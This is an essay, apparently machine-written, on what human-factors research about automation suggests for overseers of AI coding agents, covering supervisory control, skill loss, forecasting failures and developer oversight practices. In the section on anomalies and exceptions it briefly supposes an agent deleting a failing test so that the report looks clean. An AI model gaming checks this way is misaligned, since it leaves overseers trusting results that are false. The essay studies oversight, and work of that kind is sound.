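# Predicting how more capable AI will change the work of the people who oversee it

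## How automation changes the work of supervising it, and why the change is hard to foresee

Human factors is the study of how people work with machines, and of how to design the machines, training and procedures so that the work goes well. A large part of the field concerns automation. Researchers have studied it in cockpits, control rooms and operating theatres, and they keep finding that when a machine takes over a task, people have a different job, though not always a smaller one. Much of the new job is overseeing the machine. An *overseer* is a person responsible for noticing and correcting what an automated system, or an AI, does wrong.

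People who design oversight for a system that does not exist yet must guess what overseers will see, what they will have to decide, what they will have time for, and which skills they will lose. Human factors researchers call this difficulty the *envisioned world problem*. An envisioned world is a way of working that has only been proposed, so nobody can observe it. Designers faced the problem in air traffic control, spaceflight and medicine long before they faced it with AI.

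A software developer who used to write code for most of the day now hands tasks to several *AI agents*, which are AI systems that plan and take actions with tools over many steps. An agent reads the existing code, edits files, runs the tests and returns a finished change. The developer reads the change and accepts it, sends it back or repairs it by hand. Most of the typing is gone, but the developer no longer knows why each line is there, as the writer of the code would, and has to reconstruct the reasons or trust that there are some. It is also unclear whether the same developer will still be able to check code after three years of writing very little. *AI and the ironies of automation*, a blog post on the current push to automate office work, describes the usual set-up in the same terms, with agents doing the work and a human operator who monitors them and may step in if anything goes wrong.

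### Supervisory control and management by exception

Engineers in the 1970s already called this set-up *supervisory control*. A computer controls the process from moment to moment, while a person watches displays, makes small adjustments and decides when automatic control is no longer good enough. Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, described the ways of splitting authority between the two on a ten-level scale. *To Intervene or not to Intervene* (Dekker and Woods, 1999) reproduces the scale in a study of future air traffic control. The right-hand column below applies each level to a developer with a coding agent.

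| Level | What the automation does | The same level with a coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help; the person does everything | The developer writes the fix alone |
| 2 | Offers a complete set of options | The agent lists every fix it can find |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | The agent lists the three best |
| 4 | Suggests one | The agent proposes a single fix |
| 5 | Carries out the suggestion if the person approves | The agent applies the fix after a yes |
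| 6 | Gives the person limited time to veto, then acts | The agent applies the fix in ten minutes unless the developer objects |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | The agent applies the fix and reports it |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only on request | The developer has to ask what changed |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person if it decides to | The agent chooses which fixes to report |
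| 10 | Decides everything and ignores the person | The agent maintains the code by itself |

One developer can work at several levels in a single morning, such as level 5 for a change to the customer database and level 7 for tidying comments. The scale shows only how authority is divided. Dekker and Woods complain that neither the scale nor much of the writing about it deals with the mental work of moving between levels, in which a supervisor decides when to step in, how far to intervene, and when to hand control back.

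In the lower half of the table an overseer can practise *management by exception*, which means leaving the system alone until something seems to need intervention. The idea comes from factory management. In 1911 Frederick Taylor, the founder of "scientific management", wanted managers to receive only condensed reports, which an assistant had already searched for unusually good and bad results. Supervisory control gave the assistant's job to a computer. In the 1990s aviation planners proposed the same approach for crowded airspace. Aircraft would choose their own routes and keep their own distance from each other, and controllers, renamed traffic managers, would stand by to resolve conflicts. The approach is attractive for AI agents too, because one person can oversee ten of them only if most need no intervention at any given moment.

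Dekker and Woods distinguish anomalies from exceptions, which the literature had conflated. An *anomaly* is behaviour of the underlying process that departs from the standard or from expectations. An *exception* is a judgement about how well somebody else is handling a situation, or is going to handle it. For the developer, a failing test is an anomaly. The developer has no reason to step in if the agent fixes the bug but has good reason to if it deletes the test, and the test report looks equally clean in both cases. A computer can flag many anomalies by comparing a measurement with a threshold, but judging how another agent is coping is much harder to automate. Dekker and Woods point to research in which effective supervisors actively looked for information about the process and about how others were managing it, rather than waiting for reports.

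Supervisors must also decide when to intervene. If they wait, they gather more evidence and judge more accurately, but the situation may get worse until intervention is difficult or impossible. Dekker and Woods describe a 1976 report on newly automated steel plants, where supervisors could see little of what the control system was doing. They did not know how their own actions would interfere with its automatic corrections, and they frequently let anomalies escalate. They had full authority to intervene, and Sheridan's scale would have classified them correctly without showing these difficulties.

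### The substitution assumption

Plans for automation tend to assume that when a machine takes over a task, the rest of the job stays the same. Woods (2002), in *Steering the Reverberations of Technology Change on Fields of Practice*, found this *substitution assumption* so persistent among advocates of new technology that he called it the Substitution Myth.

This picture dates back to 1951, when the psychologist Paul Fitts proposed deciding which functions of air traffic control people should perform and which machines should. *The ironies of 'human factors'* (Hollnagel and Dekker, 2024) traces how this became a standard method, nicknamed MABA-MABA ("men are better at, machines are better at"). The method works only if a job can be divided into parts and one part can be swapped without disturbing the others. Woods objects on empirical grounds that, in the cases researchers have observed,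 giving the machine a larger role changed how people and machines cooperated, changed the people's own roles, and brought new complications along with the new capabilities.

For example, Woods counts at least five mechanisms for changing altitude on the computers of a commercial flight deck, at different levels of automation (*Decomposing automation*). The computers have made changing altitude easier, but the pilot now also has to choose a mechanism and keep track of which one is active. Neither duty was part of the job before, so a list of functions to hand over could not have included them.

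The substitution assumption did far more harm in the case of the Boeing 737 MAX. According to Hollnagel and Dekker, the manufacturer insisted that pilots moving from earlier 737 models needed no further training. The new aircraft carried software meant to smooth out the differences between the models for certification purposes, and neither pilots nor airlines knew it existed. The pilots had not learned about this change because the manufacturer claimed that their job had stayed the same. When the software took control and pushed the nose down, the crews faced a situation nobody had prepared them for, and two aircraft crashed.

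### The ironies of automation

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is the classic account of what the work left over after automation demands of a person. It is a short paper about industrial process control, with some examples from flight decks. Lisanne Bainbridge, a British psychologist, used "irony" to mean a result that is the direct opposite of what one would expect. Designers who regard the human operator as unreliable try to remove the operator from the system, but they leave the operator whatever tasks they could not think how to automate. These tasks can be an arbitrary collection, with little support for doing them. The operator is mostly left to watch the automation and take over when it fails, and automation undermines the operator's ability to do either.

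Taking over from an automated system requires skills that fade without use. Experienced process operators bring a plant to a new setting smoothly and with few actions, while inexperienced ones overshoot and correct, so that the output swings around the target. After years of monitoring, an expert may perform like an inexperienced operator, and cannot easily tell whether a strange reading comes from a fault in the plant or from their own clumsy correction. Operators also take over when something is already wrong, so they need more skill and a lighter workload than usual at that moment.

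Knowledge also fades when it isn't used. People easily recall what they use often, and they learn how a process works by acting on it and seeing the results, which classroom teaching does not replace. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of the day were "riding on" the skills of former manual operators, and that later generations of operators could not be expected to have those skills. Operators also need a shorter-lived kind of knowledge, a sense of what the process is doing at the moment. Manual operators would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get it, but an overseer responding to an alarm does not have that time.

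Monitoring an automated system is also hard. Experiments on vigilance had shown that even highly motivated people cannot pay effective visual attention to a source for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. Operators therefore need an alarm to alert them to problems, and somebody has to notice when the alarm breaks. Requiring operators to keep a written log does not help much, because people can write down numbers without taking them in. Sometimes the automation also hides a developing fault by correcting for it, so that no trend appears until the fault is beyond control.

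Bainbridge argued that if a computer makes decisions faster than a person can, and weighs more factors more precisely, no person can check in real time that it is deciding correctly. The overseer can only judge at some general level whether the decisions look acceptable. But if the computer has the job because human judgement was not adequate for it, the overseer's judgement is a poor standard for its decisions. Bainbridge called this monitoring "an impossible task". It gets harder as the automation gets better, so the argument applies directly to more capable AI.

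Bainbridge proposed remedies. Operators can take manual control for a short period in each shift or practise on simulators, though nobody can simulate an unknown fault, so the training has to teach general strategies. Automatic systems should fail obviously. If a person has to monitor the computer's decisions in detail, the computer should use methods and a pace that the person can follow, even if this is less efficient. These remedies take money and time, and the paper's last irony is that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need human intervention, may need the greatest investment in training.

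This argument carries over only partly to the developer. The paper relies on other people's studies, mostly of physical processes that keep moving while the operator thinks, whereas a code change usually waits. Bainbridge grants that people without time pressure can be impressive problem solvers, so the parts about hasty takeover apply weakly to a developer who can stop the agent. The vigilance limit fits best where faults are rare and the overseer has little else to do, which is not quite the position of a developer reviewing a stack of varied changes. The argument about knowledge applies fully, because reading code critically draws on having written code and seen it fail, and having an agent write the code removes most of the occasions for that.

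### The task-artifact cycle

Bainbridge compared the job before automation with the job after it. John Carroll and Mary Beth Rosson, who study how people use computers, explained why the job seldom stays settled after that change. In their *task-artifact cycle*, people's tasks set the requirements for a tool (the artifact), which designers then build. Using the tool changes the tasks, because it makes new things possible and imposes new limits, and the changed tasks set the requirements for the next tool. A designer who builds exactly what today's tasks require is therefore building for a job that the tool will change.

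Hollnagel and Dekker retell a case from heart surgery that shows one turn of the cycle. A hospital introduced a new computer system for monitoring patients on heart-lung bypass, but anaesthetic teams found that its standard displays did not let them follow rapid changes in blood pressure. The teams worked out an elaborate setup routine, which was new work created by the system. Before every operation, technicians plugged in cables, labelled and zeroed the channels, and opened a particular window. The teams came to call the result the "normal" screen, although someone had to set it up again each time.

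Woods describes a general pattern in which new technology raises demands and creates complications, and practitioners adapt because they must still meet the goals. Their adaptations hide the complications from designers. When an adaptation occasionally fails, reviewers attribute the failure to human error. As a result, even after a system is in use, its designers may not learn from experience how it changed the work.

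Woods also states a "law of stretched systems": every system operates at its capacity, and people use any improvement to reach a new intensity and tempo of activity. He illustrates it with a review of new military equipment in the 1991 Gulf War. Much of that equipment was supposed to ease the operators' burden, but commanders used almost every advance to ask for more work, at greater speed and in more complex forms. The same could happen to the developer. If agents make each change faster to produce, the team could take on more changes, and the developer could end up using the time planned for careful review to review more of them. A forecast that assumed the workload would stay the same would wrongly predict that the developer would have time to spare.

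### The envisioned world problem

Woods and Dekker (2000), in *Anticipating the effects of technological change*, argue that technological change redefines the roles of people and machines, shifts the sources of error and excellence, and often raises the pressure on operators. Researchers therefore have to predict these effects before a mature system exists, while they can still influence its design. But their evidence usually comes from present practice, so Woods and Dekker ask how a study of current work can inform the design of a system that will change the work, what counts as expertise, and how failures happen. Miller and Feigh (2019), in *Addressing the envisioned world problem*, quote this as the central question and address it for spaceflight.

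Miller and Feigh draw the problem as an arrow on a chart, with technological capability on the vertical axis and the work on the horizontal axis. They argue that any new tool also changes the work to some degree, and not necessarily in the way anyone intended. This rules out the vertical arrow that technologists like to imagine, with better tools and the same work. The people doing the work compensate for the mismatch with workarounds, or they reject the tool.

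Woods and Dekker attributed four properties to envisioned worlds. The first is *plurality*, meaning that there are several versions of how a proposed change will affect the field of practice. Suppose a company announces that its developers will soon oversee teams of agents. One manager imagines developers approving a plan before any agent starts, another imagines them reading finished changes, and a third imagines them responding only when an agent asks for help. All three versions are consistent with the announcement, but the managers would hire different people. An experiment on reading finished changes would provide very little evidence about the job the third manager imagines.

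*Underspecification* means that each version is also vague about much of what working in it would involve. In AI oversight, the rule "A human will approve every high-risk action" leaves open who sorts the actions by risk, what the approver sees, how long an approval may take and what happens when forty requests arrive at once. Small details like these can decide whether an arrangement works. *Human factors in control*, a set of lecture slides by Hollnagel (2023), gives the example of a radio clearance to an arriving aircraft. The standard wording takes 4.7 seconds to speak, and the clipped wording controllers actually use takes 3.0. With about 14 transmissions per arrival and 50 arrivals an hour, a controller makes some 700 transmissions an hour. At 4.7 seconds each, they would fill about 55 minutes of that hour, not counting pilots' readbacks. A plan that assumed the standard wording would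 therefore overestimate how long controllers spend speaking, and a plan that required it would leave them little time for anything else.

Proposals can also be *ungrounded*, meaning that they have no basis in the research on what such changes do to people and work, or even contradict it. A common promise about coding agents is that they will free developers from routine work to concentrate on hard problems. Air traffic planners made the same promise about controllers in the 1990s, and the 2015 master plan for European air traffic repeated it. Bainbridge had argued in 1983 that removing the easy parts of a task can make the hard parts harder. The promise may still come true for software, because developers can practise easily and at any time. But people who make this promise need a reason to think that developers will practise, and they usually don't give one.

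The remaining property is *overconfidence*. Advocates expect that the system, once built, will have the predicted consequences and only those. Suppose a team adds a second AI model to check the agents' code, so that human reviewers miss fewer faults. Even if the checker finds the faults it was expected to find, reviewers might skim whatever it has passed and managers might send them twice as many changes, so the number of missed faults could rise or fall. Hollnagel's slides give a larger example. The European programme aimed to triple capacity, make air traffic ten times safer, halve its costs and cut its environmental impact by 10 per cent, and Hollnagel asks whether anyone can reach all four targets at once.

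Plurality and underspecification call for different treatment from groundedness and calibration. In Hollnagel's wording, there are *always* multiple versions and descriptions are *necessarily* vague, whereas groundedness and calibration are matters of degree. On that reading, a planner cannot eliminate plurality or underspecification, and should keep considering several versions and mark the gaps in each. A planner can reduce faults in groundedness and calibration by checking claims against research and by asking what else might follow if a prediction came true.

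### Acting early on poor knowledge, or late on good

The standard argument against waiting to study a new system until it is running comes from David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). *The pacing problem, the Collingridge dilemma, technological determinism* (2018) reprints his short version, "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen". In the fuller passage, which Genus and Stirling (2018) quote in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, he argues that people can still control a technology early in its life, but do not know enough about its harmful consequences to justify doing so. By the time the consequences are apparent, control has become "costly and slow".

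A technology becomes harder to change as other things come to depend on it. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, describes how people and institutions adjust their behaviour to a technology until some groups have an interest in keeping it as it is. Oversight arrangements become harder to change in the same way. Before a company adopts coding agents, it can easily decide how large a change an agent may submit and what record the agent must leave of its reasons. Two years later, it may discover that reviewers cannot follow the changes. The rules are harder to change by then because delivery dates are based on the current pace, the team is smaller, and the developers who remember how the older code works may have left.

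Collingridge mostly advised making mistakes less harmful and easier to correct. Genus and Stirling list among his recommendations keeping several technical options open, choosing technologies that still perform well despite errors, and favouring decisions that are *corrigible*, meaning that people can still reverse or amend them. A system of many small units is easier to change than one with a few very large ones. A company could apply this by introducing agents one team at a time and keeping some teams working the old way. The advice is sound but limited for oversight, because nobody can correct a decision until somebody notices it was wrong, and that is harder when users quietly make up for a bad design, the pattern Woods describes.

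Dekker and Woods approached the dilemma from the other side, by trying to get the knowledge sooner. They acknowledged that waiting is attractive because results about a finished system are more trustworthy. But they wrote that experience in almost every field of human-machine interaction shows that it gets harder to change a system as time goes on. A researcher who waits for the full specification misses the period when findings could still have altered it. Dekker and Woods therefore asked working controllers, pilots and dispatchers to resolve invented incidents under the proposed rules for air traffic, before anyone had built the system.

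In research on existing systems, people trust a simulator largely because it resembles the real thing. A simulator of a system that nobody has built has nothing to resemble. Dekker and Woods based the validity of such studies on two other conditions: the test problems must represent the difficulties of the future work, and the participants must bring real expertise to solving them. Both conditions leave room for error, because researchers can only choose difficulties they are able to imagine, and participants gained their expertise by doing the work that the new system will take away. If Bainbridge was right about former manual operators, a test with today's experts will tend to show future oversight at its best, by people with skills that the next generation of overseers may never have had the chance to learn.

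## Past predictions compared with what happened

Engineers, regulators and researchers have predicted the effects of automation on work for decades, so some of their predictions can now be compared with what happened. Few cases allow a fair test, which needs a forecast written beforehand and an observation made after people had got used to the new work.

According to Dekker and Woods's summary of a 1976 report on Hoogovens, a Dutch steelmaker, supervisors of the newly automated plants often let faults grow. The designers must have expected supervisors to step in whenever automatic correction was not enough. That expectation did not account for supervisors' need to see what the automation was already doing about a fault. But the summary gives no count of faults or lost production. The plants were also new, so supervisors may have learned to manage them better later, and that kind of learning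 changed the result in airline cockpits.

### Two pilots instead of three

Around 1980 Boeing and Airbus were developing airliners with flight management computers and "glass cockpits", in which screens replaced many of the dials. The manufacturers wanted two pilots to fly these aircraft without a flight engineer, and the main US pilots' union objected. President Reagan appointed a task force to settle the question. *Report of the President's Task Force on Aircraft Crew Complement* (McLucas, Drinkwater and Leaf, 1981) concluded that two people could potentially fly the Boeing 757, the Boeing 767 and the Airbus A310 safely, and that safety did not justify adding a third.

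In its own forecast, the union argued that automated systems were less reliable than manufacturers claimed and often added work, that two pilots often had as much work as they could handle already, and that a third person was needed to keep watch in crowded skies. Boeing was unsure of the outcome and, according to FlightGlobal, also designed a three-person flight deck for the 767 in case unions or regulators insisted on one.

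The task force was right. Airlines flew the new aircraft with two pilots, and manufacturers dropped the flight engineer from new airliners of every size, up to the double-deck Airbus A380. Fatal accidents became rarer over the following decades. Many other things also improved in those years, so a third crew member might still have helped, but the union's worst fears did not come true.

The forecast had an advantage over most forecasts about automation because the job already existed. Two-person crews had flown smaller jets in the United States since the mid-1960s, and by 1980 they flew about 42 per cent of scheduled passenger departures. McLucas and colleagues could compare accident records, ride in the cockpits and question the pilots. They also made their conclusion conditional on each aircraft passing certification, and asked for better workload tests involving ordinary airline pilots.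 In the interviews, pilots used to two-person crews tended to think they were as safe as three-person crews, while pilots used to crews of three tended to doubt it, which is a reason for caution about relying on practitioners' opinions.

### Workload in the glass cockpit

Manufacturers also expected the glass cockpit to reduce workload. Some human factors experts thought it might increase workload, especially in the busy minutes around take-off and landing. *Human factors of advanced technology (glass cockpit) transport aircraft* (Wiener, 1989) reports on a three-year study of Boeing 757 crews at two US airlines. The pilots were enthusiastic about the aircraft but had mixed feelings about automation's effect on their workload. About half agreed with the statement "Automation does not reduce total workload since there is more to monitor now". Wiener's conference slides, *Human Factors of the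 High Technology Cockpit*, describe a shift to less physical work but heavy demands on planning, monitoring and choosing between alternatives, which could explain the split.

By contrast, Alan Roscoe, a medical consultant to the British airline Britannia Airways, found that workload was almost always noticeably lower in the 767 than in the older 737 (*Workload in the Glass Cockpit*, Roscoe, 1992). He compared the two aircraft over 73 flights, using a ten-point rating scale and the pilots' heart rates. But of the 37 pilots he interviewed who had flown the 767 for a year or more, 32 said the work had often been harder than in the 737 at first, especially just before and during departure. After about six months, most found it appreciably easier.

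Roscoe also complained that Wiener's statement was leading, since it supplied a reason for agreeing with it. *Pilot Attitudes Toward Automation* (Hutchins, Holder and Hayward, 1999) reports a later survey that put a set of Wiener's statements to 757 and 767 pilots at another US airline and received 562 usable replies. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), the workload statement averaged 2.69, so pilots leaned towards saying that automation did reduce their work. The leading wording cannot explain that change, but experience might, because these pilots had more than twice as many hours in the aircraft as Wiener's, and those with the most hours in automated aircraft were the least inclined to agree. The comparison is loose, since the airline was different and only a fifth of the pilots returned the survey, but the result fits Roscoe's account of a hard first six months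 followed by easier work.

Neither camp had paid much attention to how the work would divide between the two pilots. Roscoe found that automation could reduce the workload of the pilot who was flying while increasing that of the other, who had to keep entering selections into the system. In simulated emergencies such as an engine failure, the pilot who wasn't flying sometimes had the higher workload. Roscoe suggested that a captain might therefore take the controls to have more time to think. A forecast of average workload per cockpit would not have shown this difference between the pilots.

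### The air traffic programme

Miller and Feigh cite a 14-year, $5 billion effort to automate US air traffic control that never went into service. They blame the developers for concentrating on technology and never adequately defining the future work, but the audited record is more complicated than their account.

In the early 1980s, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) began the Advanced Automation System to replace the computers and workstations in airport towers, in the terminal facilities that handle traffic near airports, and in the centres that handle aircraft en route. In 1983 it expected to spend $2.5 billion and finish in 1996, according to GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. The expected benefits included more productive controllers, lower operating costs and the automation of many controller functions, according to a summary of GAO's *FAA's Advanced Automation System*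 (1986). Gary Nelson, who worked on the programme at the FAA's research contractor Mitre, recalls its most ambitious part in *AERA 3 and the NAS Plan* (2024). He says the 1985 plan promised that by 2000 software would handle the moment-to-moment control of en route traffic, and controllers would supervise it.

Li (1994), in *Advanced Automation System*, told Congress on behalf of its auditors that the FAA had expected in 1988 to spend $4.3 billion and finish in 1998, but that by late 1993 the estimated cost had risen to $5.9 billion. In 1994 the FAA estimated that the cost could reach $7 billion, with key parts up to eight years late, and it broke up the programme. The Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *Advance Automation System* (1998) put total spending at about $2.6 billion, excluding FAA salaries, and the loss at about $1.5 billion. One of the five segments was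 finished, and another continued as a simpler project to replace controllers' displays. The programme failed badly, but it cost about half the amount given in the retold version.

Some of the trouble came from not knowing how controllers would work. Controllers followed each flight on a paper strip, and the FAA could not settle what the electronic replacement should look like or how the screens should be laid out. It had also planned to merge more than 230 facilities into 23, but scaled back that plan in 1993. Li estimated that redesigning one component after that change would cost an extra $100 million.

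Other causes had little to do with controllers. The FAA demanded that key systems be out of service for no more than about three seconds a year, and IBM tried to meet the target with a very complicated design. By 1994 the contractor had, on average, rewritten every line of the main workstation software once. The FAA accepted five minutes a year for the successor projects. The National Research Council's *The Future of Air Traffic Control* (1998) warns against using such exact reliability figures as design targets, because nobody can estimate the reliability of people and software well, or foresee every kind of failure. It gives the example of a construction worker who cut the power to New York's approach control with a digger. The Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General also faulted the FAA for weak oversight of the contractor and for doing research, development and production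 at the same time. Miller and Feigh's diagnosis is therefore at most part of the explanation.

The case is also a poor test of the forecast about controllers. Nobody ever supervised traffic through the full system, so we don't know whether controllers could have done it. Nelson knew of only one planned en route automation function that was in use by 2011, a tool for checking flight plans.

Nelson also remembers a forecast that held. In 1987, Mitre analysts used their own risk analysis to estimate the programme's cost at well above the FAA's figure, and seven years later the official estimate had risen close to theirs. They also concluded that running costs would not fall as the FAA hoped, partly because each controller position would have more screens and processors to maintain. This is weak evidence, because Nelson wrote it decades later without the original results. But cost was probably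 easier to forecast than changes in controllers' work, because analysts could study a long history of overruns but had no comparable record of people supervising automated air traffic control.

### Electronic medical records

In 2005 Hillestad and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, forecast in *Can Electronic Medical Record Systems Transform Health Care?* that electronic records could eventually save the United States more than $81 billion a year. The estimate assumed that most providers would adopt the records, connect them to each other and use them effectively. Hospitals and doctors' offices did adopt them.

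Eight years later two other RAND researchers, Kellermann and Jones, went back to the forecast. They found mixed evidence on efficiency and safety, while annual health spending had grown by about $800 billion. Spending might have grown faster without the records, so that figure alone does not refute the forecast. They attributed the results to slow adoption, systems that were hard to use and did not exchange data, and providers' failure to reorganise care around them. The savings depended on changes in work that the forecast had assumed would happen.

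Meanwhile, doctors took on work that the savings estimate left out. Miller and Feigh list longer data entry, screens that did not match the order of clinical work, interrupted conversations with patients, too much information and worse notes. In a 2016 study, Sinsky and colleagues observed 57 US physicians for 430 hours. The physicians spent 27 per cent of their office day face to face with patients and 49 per cent on records and desk work, and those who kept diaries reported another one to two hours of work each night. The study had no comparison group using paper, so it measured the burden but not how much of it the software caused. Downing, Bates and Longhurst pointed out in 2018 that US doctors wrote notes nearly four times as long as doctors in other countries who used the same software. They blamed US billing and documentation rules for much of the difference, so a forecast based only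 on the software could not have predicted it.

### Hinton and the radiologists

In November 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, one of the inventors of modern neural networks, told a conference in Toronto that "people should stop training radiologists now". He said it was obvious that AI would read scans better than radiologists within five years, then added that it might take ten.

By 2025 hospitals were short of radiologists. Deena Mousa reported in *AI isn't replacing radiologists* (2025) that US training programmes offered a record 1,208 radiology positions that year, 4 per cent more than in 2024, and that radiologists' average pay was about $520,000, 48 per cent higher than in 2015. Steve Lohr reported in *Your A.I. Radiologist Will Not Be With You Soon* (2025) that the Mayo Clinic employed more than 400 radiologists, 55 per cent more than in 2016. Mayo's radiologists used AI every day to sharpen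 images, flag suspicious scans and take measurements. Software that measured kidney volume saved one of them 15 to 30 minutes per examination.

Hinton reasoned from a claim about one task, reading images, to a claim about a whole occupation. Radiologists also choose examinations, talk to other doctors and patients, perform procedures and take legal responsibility for the reading. In one older study that Mousa cites, reading images took only 36 per cent of their time. Hinton also left out demand, which can grow because faster reading allows hospitals to order more scans. He told Lohr that his 2016 remark was too broad, that he had meant only image analysis, and that he was wrong about timing but not direction. He may turn out to be right about image analysis. But hospitals that had followed his advice on training would have made the shortage of radiologists worse, and the mistake would have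 taken years to correct because radiologists need years of training after medical school.

### A trial with coding assistants

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, by Becker, Rush, Barnes and colleagues, describes a 2025 experiment that recorded both the forecasts and the outcome. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, recruited 16 developers who had worked for an average of five years on large, established open-source projects. The developers listed 246 real tasks, such as bug fixes and new features, and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly chose which tasks the developers could use AI for. On those tasks, the developers mostly used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in assistant, running the Claude models of early 2025.

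Before the experiment, the developers expected AI to reduce the time their tasks took by 24 per cent. Afterwards, they believed it had reduced the time by 20 per cent. AI had actually increased it by 19 per cent, with a confidence interval from 2 to 39 per cent. Outside experts in economics and machine learning had predicted a reduction of nearly 40 per cent.

Screen recordings showed that, with AI, developers spent less time writing code and searching for information, and more time writing prompts, waiting for answers and checking the results. They accepted fewer than 44 per cent of the AI's suggestions. Reviewing and cleaning up its output took about 9 per cent of their time, which was too little to explain the whole slowdown. The developers also knew their own code very well, which left less for the AI to contribute, and the projects had strict unwritten standards that it had no access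 to.

The sample was small and the tools are now far out of date. METR started a second experiment in August 2025 and published early results in February 2026. Developers from the first experiment now finished tasks about 18 per cent faster with AI, and newly recruited developers about 4 per cent faster, though the uncertainty range for both estimates included no effect. The estimate had gone from a slowdown to a speedup within about a year. Many developers no longer wanted to work without AI even part of the time, so some declined to take part and others held back the tasks on which they expected AI to help most. METR therefore thought the true gains were probably larger. The change in developers' habits also made the original comparison hard to repeat, and METR decided to redesign the experiment.

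For oversight, the developers' misjudgment of their own speed matters more than the slowdown itself. They had just done the work, and they still thought they had been faster when they had been slower. Asking overseers whether a new system saves them time is therefore not enough to establish whether it does.

### Warnings about lost skills

Bainbridge warned in 1983 that people who supervise automation would lose the skills they need to take over from it. Pilots have reported the same worry ever since. In the survey by Hutchins and colleagues, pilots' agreement with a statement of concern about losing flying skills averaged 3.43 out of 5. More pilots agreed strongly than in Wiener's survey ten years earlier, although pilots had become more positive about automation overall. When the Flight Safety Foundation (2010) asked pilots about the issue, 33 per cent of the 105 who answered said that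 the loss of traditional flying skills was a significant issue in their daily work. One wrote, "As I hand-fly less, I become more dependent on the automation."

A third of respondents is a sizeable minority, but these are opinions, and the coding trial showed how wrong such opinions can be. In 2014, Casner and colleagues tested the skills directly by having 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747 simulator with parts of the automation switched off. The pilots' instrument scanning and handling of the controls had held up fairly well, even among those who seldom practised. They had more trouble keeping track of their position without a map display, working out the next navigation step and recognising failed instruments. Bainbridge's warning was right in general, but manual control, which she had also expected to suffer, suffered less than the thinking that goes with it. Researchers have since begun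 to measure similar losses among people who use AI.

Over-reliance followed a similar course. In 1981, supporters of two-person crews told the task force that a third person with little to do would get bored. The two pilots who remained got bored too. Wiener reported that many pilots feared complacency, and Roscoe, who was otherwise reassuring about the glass cockpit, found signs that pilots were sometimes under-alert during automatic flight, mostly when cruising at night.

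### Do failures get written up more often?

Most of these cases are on record because somebody had a reason to write about them. Congress ordered the audit of the air traffic programme because the programme had gone wrong, and the audit has only a few lines on the segment that worked, a replacement for communications equipment. Human factors researchers also have a professional interest in examples where designers ignored human factors. And failures can be exaggerated when people retell them, as the $5 billion figure suggests.

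One way to correct for this is to study projects without selecting them by outcome. *Why Your IT Project May Be Riskier Than You Think* (Flyvbjerg and Budzier, 2011) does this for 1,471 information technology projects. The average project went over budget by 27 per cent, but one in six overran by about 200 per cent. The air traffic programme's final estimate of $7 billion was 180 per cent above the 1983 figure, which puts it close to that group. Someone who learned about technology projects only from famous failures would therefore greatly overestimate how often they go this badly, though such failures are fairly common.

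That study measured money and time. No comparable list exists for predictions about operators' work. People forget designers' successful predictions, because a system that works as planned leaves little to explain. They also forget warnings that came to nothing, such as the union's case for a third crew member. The cases in this section can therefore show how predictions go wrong, but not how often. This problem affects METR's first trial least, because the researchers collected the forecasts before anyone knew the result.

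### Which predictions did better

The coding trial shows that forecasters can get the direction of a change wrong, not just its size. Forecasts did better when they concerned one part of the work. The developers were right to expect less typing, and Wiener's pilots were right that there was more to monitor. The total was harder to predict because less work in one part can be outweighed by more in another, so a small error about either can reverse the predicted direction. A forecast for reviewers of AI-written code should therefore give separate estimates for reading, testing, waiting and repairing, so that people can see later which one was wrong.

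Predictions with dates were the least accurate. The air traffic programme missed its target dates of 1996, 1998 and 2000, and radiologists were still in demand in 2021, when Hinton's five years ended. Predictions of general patterns held up longer, but they were also harder to prove wrong. Bainbridge did not say how fast skills would fade, and Wiener's finding that workload "may be increased or decreased" could not have turned out false. The task force's forecast was both specific and correct, which is rarer, but the task force had fifteen years of flights by two-person crews to draw on, and few people planning how to oversee AI have similar evidence.

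How people would adapt over time was the hardest part to predict, and early measurements were often misleading. The 767 was harder work than the 737 for pilots new to it, but easier after half a year. AI slowed the developers in METR's study in early 2025, yet a year later many of them would not work without it. Time does not always help, however. Doctors who were thoroughly used to electronic records still worked on them at home in the evening. An overseer's first weeks with a new AI system are therefore a poor basis for deciding how many people the oversight will need, and any forecast based on them should include a date for measuring again.

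## What people who oversee AI agents do now

Hinton's forecast about radiologists treated one task as the whole job, a mistake that anyone who had spent a week in a radiology department could have corrected. Avoiding such mistakes is the main reason to start a prediction by closely observing the work people do today. Observation shows which parts of a job a new system would affect. It also reveals work that no job description mentions, such as the routine the anaesthetic teams invented to get a usable screen, and gives forecasters a baseline for checking their predictions later.

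The reason behind a habit matters more for a forecast than the habit itself. If reviewers read every line because the changes are short, they will probably stop when the changes get long, but an observer who knew only that they read every line would expect them to continue. The developers in METR's study misjudged their own speed, so interviews and surveys are better evidence of what overseers pay attention to than of how well they oversee. Usage logs record what people clicked but not why.

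### How seventeen developers oversee their agents

Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers for about an hour each in July and August 2025. They recruited through professional contacts and those contacts' referrals. Everyone they accepted used agents at work at least weekly, and 12 used them daily. Thirteen had programmed for seven years or more. Twelve of the 17 worked at Microsoft, the researchers' own employer, because confidentiality agreements made developers at other firms wary of talking.

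The researchers asked developers what they did before, during and after an agent's run, without defining oversight for them. They sorted the answers into four forms of work, and admit that the questions partly shaped these categories.

*A priori control* means setting limits before giving the agent a task. Developers wrote standing instructions for the agent to read, listed files it must never delete, or barred it from using certain code libraries. Some spent a lot of time on this, while others kept the default settings. Several felt they had little control over how the agent worked, whatever they did. One used an agent that another team had installed and did not know which model it ran.

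In *co-planning*, the developer and the agent work out a plan together before the agent writes any code. Developers questioned the agent's proposals and split large tasks into pieces they could test separately. One developer wrote the few crucial lines by hand when the agent kept misunderstanding what was needed. They did this to reduce later review and repair, but they found it hard to judge how much detail an agent needed, and at some point explaining the task took more work than doing it.

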